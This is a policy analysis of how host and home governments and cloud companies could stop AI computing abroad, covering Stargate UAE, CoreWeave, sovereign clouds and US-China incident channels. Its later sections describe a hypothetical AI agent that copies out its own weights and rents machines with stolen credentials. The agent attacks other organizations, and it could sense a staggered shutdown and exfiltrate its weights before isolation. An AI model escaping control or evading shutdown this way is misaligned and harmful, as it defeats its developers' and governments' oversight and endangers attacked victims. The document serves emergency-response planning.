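When an American company runs a data center abroad, the host government can send police to the building, cut its electricity and order local carriers to disconnect it. The US government normally can't do any of that, but it can order the company to stop the machines remotely through the company's control plane. This split helps in an emergency because either government may be able to stop the site without the other. Many Europeans see the US power as a danger because Washington could also use it to cut off services that their governments and companies need.

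### What each government can reach

The host government can physically intervene at a data center, but backup power limits the effect of cutting it off from the grid. The government can also order the company's local subsidiary to help, but the local staff may not have the credentials to stop a particular customer's machines.

The home government can act through the company's headquarters, which controls customer accounts, software updates and often the model. It can also restrict sales of new chips. American companies have used this control on foreign customers on their own initiative. Amazon shut down the accounts of the Israeli spyware company NSO in 2021 after an investigation by Amnesty International, according to Collins and Bronk (2025) in *AI Geoeconomics*. China's government has similar influence over data centers that Alibaba or Huawei runs abroad.

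The host's and the company's controls can also interfere with each other. If the host cuts every network connection first, the company may be unable to send a stop command, and the machines will keep running. It would be better for the company to stop the machines before the host cuts the connections, unless the AI system is already copying itself out and the connections must be cut immediately.

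### Stargate UAE

OpenAI's first Stargate site outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's chips, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. He would therefore probably advise on an emergency while also controlling the company that owns the buildings.

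The first 200 megawatts were almost finished by October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. If all of that power goes to computing equipment as dense as Abilene's, it will support about 172,000 H100 equivalents, enough to run roughly 950 copies of a model that fills one rack.

The US government had influence over the site through export licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and to the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish. G42 said its compliance framework, approved under Commerce Department guidelines, would govern the chips (Hit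 96.7's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). The licenses also limited remote access from China, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

A new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), replaced this arrangement on July 10, 2026. It lets UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can too, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or the Commerce Department renews it.

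Companies that are not on the list still need a license, and rules against particular end uses and end users apply to everyone, so the Just Security article slightly overstates the change when it describes the restrictions as lifted. But it is probably right that Washington will now know less about what happens in Emirati data centers. That would make an emergency halt harder, because officials could have learned from reports required under a license whose workloads were running there.

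Even the old licenses did not let anyone turn off a chip. The US government can enforce a license condition only before delivery, or afterward by threatening to refuse the next shipment. To stop a model at Stargate UAE quickly, it would have to instruct OpenAI or Oracle to do so. It would have less influence over chips that G42 runs for its own customers, unless G42 does become an American company.

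A hostile neighbor can also stop a data center, as the war with Iran has shown. Drones directly struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE, damaging the buildings and disrupting their power, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary developing the Stargate site, says its data centers kept running.

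### CoreWeave in Britain

The neocloud CoreWeave has two British data centers, in Crawley and London Docklands, and plans a third in Scotland. Ben Richardson, a CoreWeave executive, told members of Parliament that customers build and run models on the machines through the company's own orchestration software (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). CoreWeave therefore controls access to the machines, while its customers control their models.

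| Lever | Stargate UAE | CoreWeave's sites in England | Government with the most direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Khazna | CoreWeave, or its landlord where it leases | Host |
| Electricity | Abu Dhabi's mostly state-owned power companies | UK Power Networks, a private company | Host |
| Network | Carriers in the UAE, where the state has large shareholdings | Private carriers | Host |
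| Cloud | Oracle | CoreWeave | United States |
| Model | OpenAI | CoreWeave's customers | The developer's home country |
| New chips and firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia | United States |

The British government would have to work through more private companies than the UAE's would. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment. These regulations could probably require a utility or a data center operator to act, but nobody has tested them on an AI system.

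CoreWeave does not currently need an American license to send its chips to Britain. American rules require a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain destinations and for companies headquartered in China and some other countries, according to the Federal Register. If the department changed this policy, CoreWeave might have trouble expanding in Britain, but its installed machines would keep working.

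### Chinese customers in Malaysia

Halting AI computing in a Malaysian data center could involve three governments. A local investor quoted by Collins and Bronk said in 2025 that Chinese companies were the main clients of data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A Chinese developer's model might therefore run on American chips in a Malaysian building. Malaysia has authority over the building and China over the developer, but the United States' influence is mainly over future chip shipments.

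In May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China need a license even if the chips go to Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE (Mondaq, 2026). This restricts Chinese companies that import the chips themselves. It does less to restrict those that rent machines from a Malaysian company, and it doesn't stop machines already there.

Collins and Bronk also warn that companies linked to China may be able to influence power grids and 147 power plants across Southeast Asia. That might give Beijing some control over a host country's electricity, but owning a power plant is a poor way to stop one data center, because the grid would normally replace the missing electricity from other plants and only the grid company could disconnect the site.

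### The prosecutor's email

European worries about an American cut-off grew after a dispute over one email account. In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Citing court staff, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment.

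In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That could be true even though Khan lost his account, because Microsoft could have kept serving the rest of the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that the company stayed in contact with the court when the account was disconnected.

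In February 2026, the Microsoft executive Hugh Milward gave the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee a different explanation. He said that the court itself had decided to cut Khan off, and that customers can switch their own users on and off. Martin Wrigley, a member of Parliament at the hearing, objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account, but Milward maintained that the decision was the court's. Milward's explanation was technically possible, since an organization's administrators and its provider can usually both disable an account, but it is still unclear who disabled Khan's.

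Dutch politicians worried about what else American sanctions might reach, and one member of parliament asked whether ordinary citizens could lose their Microsoft and bank accounts, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*. Milward argued that Microsoft wouldn't have a business for long if it willingly cut off customers. That is a good reason to expect the company to resist, but sanctions can force a company to act against its will. European law can have the same effect on others, as when the Indian refiner Nayara lost its Microsoft services over EU sanctions.

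On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it, according to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026). The court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that temporary licenses still allow email, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University thinks this exception is meant to avoid strengthening Europe's case for digital independence.

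For AI, the June 2026 order to Anthropic is better evidence of the risk than Khan's email. The order cut off European customers' access to Fable 5 within hours, and they had no say in the decision.

### What sovereign clouds move to Europe

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service supposed to stay under local control. Some European versions existed before the email dispute, but American companies have expanded them since. Microsoft announced a broader set of options in June 2025, and Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. These services differ in how much control they transfer.

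| Type of offer | What moves to Europe | What stays in American hands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal promises, such as Microsoft's commitment to defend government customers in US courts | More European oversight, and perhaps some delay before a cut-off | All the technical levers |
| Encryption keys that the customer holds | The power to make stored data or model weights unreadable | The power to stop the machines |
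| A separate cloud with European staff, such as Amazon's | Daily operation of the control plane | Ownership, software development and updates |
| American software run by a European company, such as S3NS in France, which Thales controls and which uses Google's technology | The control plane and the company that operates it | Software updates and technical support |
| Software that can run disconnected on the customer's own machines, such as Microsoft's Azure Local | Nearly all immediate control | Updates, and often license renewals |
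| European software on a European company's machines | The software too | Supply of American accelerators |

Legal promises provide the least protection. If a court rejected Microsoft's challenge to an order, Microsoft could still carry out the order. Amazon's separate cloud would make compliance harder, because European employees would have to cooperate or someone would have to work around them, but Amazon still owns the business.

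A European operator such as S3NS could refuse an American order and keep its machines running. But it would eventually need security fixes, and without them its cloud would become easier to attack. Disconnected software has a similar limit. Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Azure Local can run disconnected "over a period of time" for certain types of work.

All six types still need foreign accelerators to run advanced AI. This dependence limits how fast a European cloud can grow, but Nvidia has no known way to turn off the chips already installed.

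### What Europe gains and loses in an emergency

A cloud that can keep running despite an American cut-off can also keep running despite an American attempt to stop a dangerous AI system. If such a system ran on S3NS, Google couldn't suspend the customer's account as it suspended Railway's. If it ran on a disconnected Microsoft installation, Microsoft might not know it was there.

Suppose that the American provider and a European operator each have an 80% chance of stopping a site in time, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

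1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

Without the American provider, the chance falls to 80%. But the provider could also stop the service by mistake or under political pressure. If each party had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping it in a given year, removing one would cut the combined risk from about 2% to 1%.

European governments might reasonably accept this exchange, because they would gain the power to order a precise shutdown without asking Washington. A European operator with trained staff on duty at all hours could also be more reliable than a distant American company. The loss would be greater for other countries, which could no longer ask Microsoft or Google to stop a system that was attacking them from Europe.

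An AI system in an installation disconnected from the whole internet can't easily attack anyone outside. A data center that has cut its link to Microsoft but kept its other connections is more worrying, because a system there could still do harm and Microsoft could no longer stop it.

An operator could keep some of the benefit of both arrangements by letting the American company send a stop request that takes effect only if European staff approve it. The company could then share what it knows about the danger without Washington being able to shut down the service on its own. Waiting for approval would add a few minutes if the staff were ready, and the shutdown could fail completely if nobody answered.

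### Countries that supply the chip industry

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have much more influence over future AI computing than over computers already running. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's accelerators. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialized memory that accelerators need, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and manufacturing equipment.

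If these countries withheld supplies, the effect would be slow, because chips take months to make and companies would keep installing those already finished. If the world's stock of AI computing would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5 in a year, a complete stop to new chips would leave it at 20 million H100 equivalents instead of 50 million. The existing chips could keep running until they wore out.

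## What a joint response by several countries would require

If a dangerous AI system is running in three countries, the halt is complete only when the slowest of them has acted. In the example below, American companies isolate their machines after about three hours, and a Chinese cloud company takes eight. Most of the durations in the example are guesses. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they haven't said what either would do after a warning.

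### One system at three sites

Suppose an American developer's AI agent has copied its own weights out of the company and used stolen credentials to rent machines in three countries. One copy runs on a large American cloud provider's machines in Virginia. Another runs in Abu Dhabi, where an American company operates the cloud inside an Emirati company's building. A third runs on a Chinese company's cloud in Shanghai. The copies exchange messages and are breaking into other organizations. The developer wants to stop them but controls none of the machines.

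Once the developer's monitoring raises the alarm, the response could go like this:

1. The developer tells both American cloud companies and the US government. It gives them the copies' IP addresses, the times of the attacks and a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short number computed from the file. The fingerprint lets others recognize an unaltered copy without having one themselves.
2. American officials pass this information to the Chinese government. They also tell the UAE's government, which can send people to the building.
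3. Each cloud company finds the account and prepares to isolate it. In China, a regulator instructs the company to do so.
4. At an agreed moment, all three companies cut the copies off from the network through their control planes. Their own staff can still reach the machines.
5. Staff pause the system, copy the evidence, stop the machines and lock the disks.
6. Each company confirms the halt, and everyone watches for new copies.

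| Step | Virginia | Abu Dhabi | Shanghai | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff receive and assess the alert | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min | Sourced, but only as OpenAI's target for its own severe alerts |
| The warning reaches the cloud company | 15 min | 30 min | 180 min | Assumed |
| The company finds the account and agrees to act | 60 min | 90 min | 240 min | Assumed |
| The company isolates the machines | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | Assumed |
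| The company confirms the halt | 15 min | 15 min | 60 min | Assumed |
| Total | 2 h 35 min | 3 h 20 min | 9 h 5 min | |

The whole halt takes as long as the longest column, just over nine hours. That total wouldn't change if the hyperscaler in Virginia did its part instantly, but it would fall to 6 hours and 35 minutes if the warning reached the Chinese company in 30 minutes instead of three hours. The best way to speed up a joint halt is therefore to help the slowest participant, even if it is a rival.

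The alert may take longer than the 60-minute target. On July 19, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to get from an alarm to its first halt. If the alert took that long, the three-site halt would take more than 13 hours.

The shutdown is easiest to confirm in Virginia, where the hyperscaler can show from its control plane that the machines are off and the disks locked. The operator in Abu Dhabi can do the same, and an Emirati official can inspect the racks. For Shanghai, the American government would have to rely on a Chinese report and on indirect signs, such as the end of the attacks. A copy that had lost its connection but was still running would produce the same signs. Chinese officials would have just as much trouble checking what the Americans told them.

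Washington would also have a reason not to send the warning, because after the halt the Chinese authorities would have disks with an American company's model weights on them. The two governments could agree to erase the disks in front of witnesses, but that would destroy evidence. Staying silent would protect the weights only until someone in China noticed them, and the copy would keep attacking in the meantime.

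### Networks first, then power

Isolating the network first cuts the copies off within minutes, and staff can then save the evidence before they turn off the racks. Cutting the grid supply first would be a mistake at all three sites, because backup power would keep the machines and their network equipment running. Staff should cut power first only if someone on site can immediately open the breakers to the right racks, or if the system has taken over the control plane and the routers.

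Deciding whether the sites should act together is harder. If each company acted as soon as it was ready, Virginia would isolate its copy after 2 hours and 20 minutes, and Shanghai would follow 5 hours and 45 minutes later. The Shanghai copy would detect that the others had stopped responding. If it had somewhere to send its weights, it could send out a terabyte of them every 13 minutes over an assumed 10-gigabit-per-second connection, or about 25 times before it was isolated.

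Waiting for Shanghai would avoid this warning but leave the other copies online for at least five more hours, which would be hard to justify if they were attacking hospitals. The companies could quietly limit the copies' outgoing traffic while waiting. At one megabit per second, sending a terabyte would take about 93 days. Short commands would still get through, and the system might detect the limit, so the American companies would also need a deadline after which they would act without China.

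### The question of who is attacking

The timetable starts when the developer recognizes the attacking system as its own. The victims would see attacks from Virginia, Abu Dhabi and Shanghai, and might reasonably suspect a government or a criminal group. OpenAI realized that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how American officials might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president on security. They had to diagnose a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, discuss courses of action and recommend a response.

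The participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. In the three-site case, for example, Washington needs to share technical details with Beijing quickly if the attack in Shanghai comes from an escaped American system, but if the Chinese government is behind it, sharing them would show the attacker what the Americans know.

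Many participants thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond to such an attack. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as widely as the scenario described. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

An exercise with four runs can't show what a real president would do, and it covered only the American side. The disagreement is still informative because it arose even though the attackers in the scenario really were AI agents. A joint plan could reduce the problem by listing steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating the attacking machines and preserving their disks.

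### What the US-China channel offers so far

A direct channel could shorten the three hours that the warning takes to reach the Chinese company in the example. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. On September 25, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

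*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than the difference in names. If credentials were stolen, for example, an American official might not think a call was justified, and a Chinese official might not expect one.

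On November 10, Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't include who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

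Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so even if both countries keep to it, it wouldn't help a cloud company stop an escaped civilian system.

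The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place.

The channel also depends on what companies tell their governments. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's leading developers now provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines either. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's.

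China's government has more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that it divides AI oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, two ministries, the national planning commission and other bodies. Passing a warning from Washington between them could take hours. If the Chinese cloud company discovered the attack first, it would normally have one to four hours to report it to its own authorities, but nothing in the published texts would then require Beijing to tell Washington.

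The Chinese and US militaries already have a crisis communication group, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). It could serve as a backup, but using a military line might make a technical accident look like an attack. Each country would do better to name a civilian duty officer who can reach its cloud companies at any hour. The officers could agree on a standard message and practice with a harmless test system. None of this would require either country to slow its AI development.

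### Relying on American action alone

One argument for relying on American action is that companies based in the United States own at least 78% of the world's AI computing power, and three of them own more than half. The US government could reach the Virginia and Abu Dhabi copies by contacting two American companies, without telling a rival about the incident or waiting for it to act. This would be enough in many emergencies, because a developer and its cloud partners often hold the only copies of the weights.

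However, nobody outside China could stop the Shanghai copy without sabotage. Even on the lowest estimate, Chinese companies own about a million H100 equivalents, enough to run more than 5,000 copies of a model that fills one rack. If the United States stopped every accelerator its companies own, it would do itself enormous harm, and the system could still be running.

A halt by one country also helps its competitors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expect that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, another competitor would have time to catch up, probably in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit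 that believes current AI development is likely to lead to human extinction.

This estimate is for a long pause in development, but an emergency halt could be much shorter. If the American lead is 26 weeks and Chinese developers keep working at the same pace, stopping all American development for a week would shorten the lead by about 4%. Stopping one model for an evening would have almost no effect on it. Fear of falling behind is therefore a weak reason to delay a brief, narrow halt, though it makes China's participation much more important in a long one.

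American policy may also be reducing how much AI computing the United States can halt by itself. On November 16, the Commerce Department took steps to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese developers move this work from American-run clouds to machines in China, American companies can no longer suspend it. The restrictions may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but they make Chinese help more important in an emergency.

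The United States could reasonably stop the copies it can reach without asking anyone's permission, but that would not be enough if even one copy were running in China.

### Proposals for a coordinated halt

Several groups have proposed ways to halt AI internationally. Most are meant to prevent dangerous development over the course of years. An emergency needs a faster response, but some of the same preparations would help.

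*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also from MIRI, rates how ready the necessary technology is. A "high" rating means that no technological hurdles remain, and "low" means that no working prototype exists. The paper gives a high rating to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting what they do, and a low rating to controls built into chips and to hardware that reports a chip's location. The location rating may now be too pessimistic, since Nvidia's monitoring service is already in use.

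These ratings leave out law and politics. A government may not be able to make an operator shut down a data center in time, even if the operator has the technical means to do it. The paper also compares five broader plans, including a worldwide stop to chip production and a strategy in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Only one plan, Last-minute Wake-up, begins with an emergency, after which governments would set up worldwide monitoring of AI computing.

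For the emergency itself, the paper's appendix recommends finding the machines, preventing the system from renting more, and building safeguards into power grids and stock markets so that failures don't spread. According to the paper, shutdown would be fairly straightforward if the system is only in data centers, but might be impossible if it has spread to personal computers.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes between an Off Switch and a Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI on demand. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI, which could last for decades. The distinction is politically useful because a government that opposes a moratorium might still want the ability to stop a system in an emergency. But the paper is mainly a list of about 400 research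 questions, including what a suitable emergency response plan would be.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is much more specific. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a hidden group of that size would need:

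10<sup>22</sup> / (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

A hidden cluster of 16 H100 chips would need almost five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, so the limit on hidden chips fits the limits on training well. It is less reliable for inference, because a one-terabyte model could just fit in the cluster's 1.28 terabytes of memory (80 gigabytes per chip), though it might run slowly.

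The draft agreement would help a great deal in the three-site case, because all three data centers would probably be monitored sites. Inspectors could then confirm the halt in Shanghai, which nobody outside China can do now. But the agreement would still allow companies to run existing models, so coalition members would need a separate procedure for stopping one quickly.

Al Ramiah and colleagues base their "pause button" on chips that enforce limits or need their licenses renewed, a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on customers, and export controls. They want to block large training runs before a dangerous model exists. In the three-site case the model is already trained, so the registry and identity checks would probably help most, by showing where the machines are and who rents them.

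| Proposal | Levers it assumes | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Chip tracking, data center inspections and restrictions, chip controls | Operators can stop their sites, but no authority has a complete list of chips |
| Barnett and Scher | An Off Switch that combines technical, legal and institutional powers | Separate national powers, mostly meant for other purposes |
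| Scher and colleagues | Monitored data centers, inspectors and limits on training | No agreement or inspectors |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Limits and licenses in chips, a registry, identity checks and export controls | Export controls, with some identity checks by companies |

An agreement like MIRI's is politically a long way off. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Xi told him that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments could share the phone numbers of duty officers without contradicting either position. Agreeing to place foreign inspectors in data centers would be much harder, but without inspectors each government would have to take the other's word that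 a copy had stopped.
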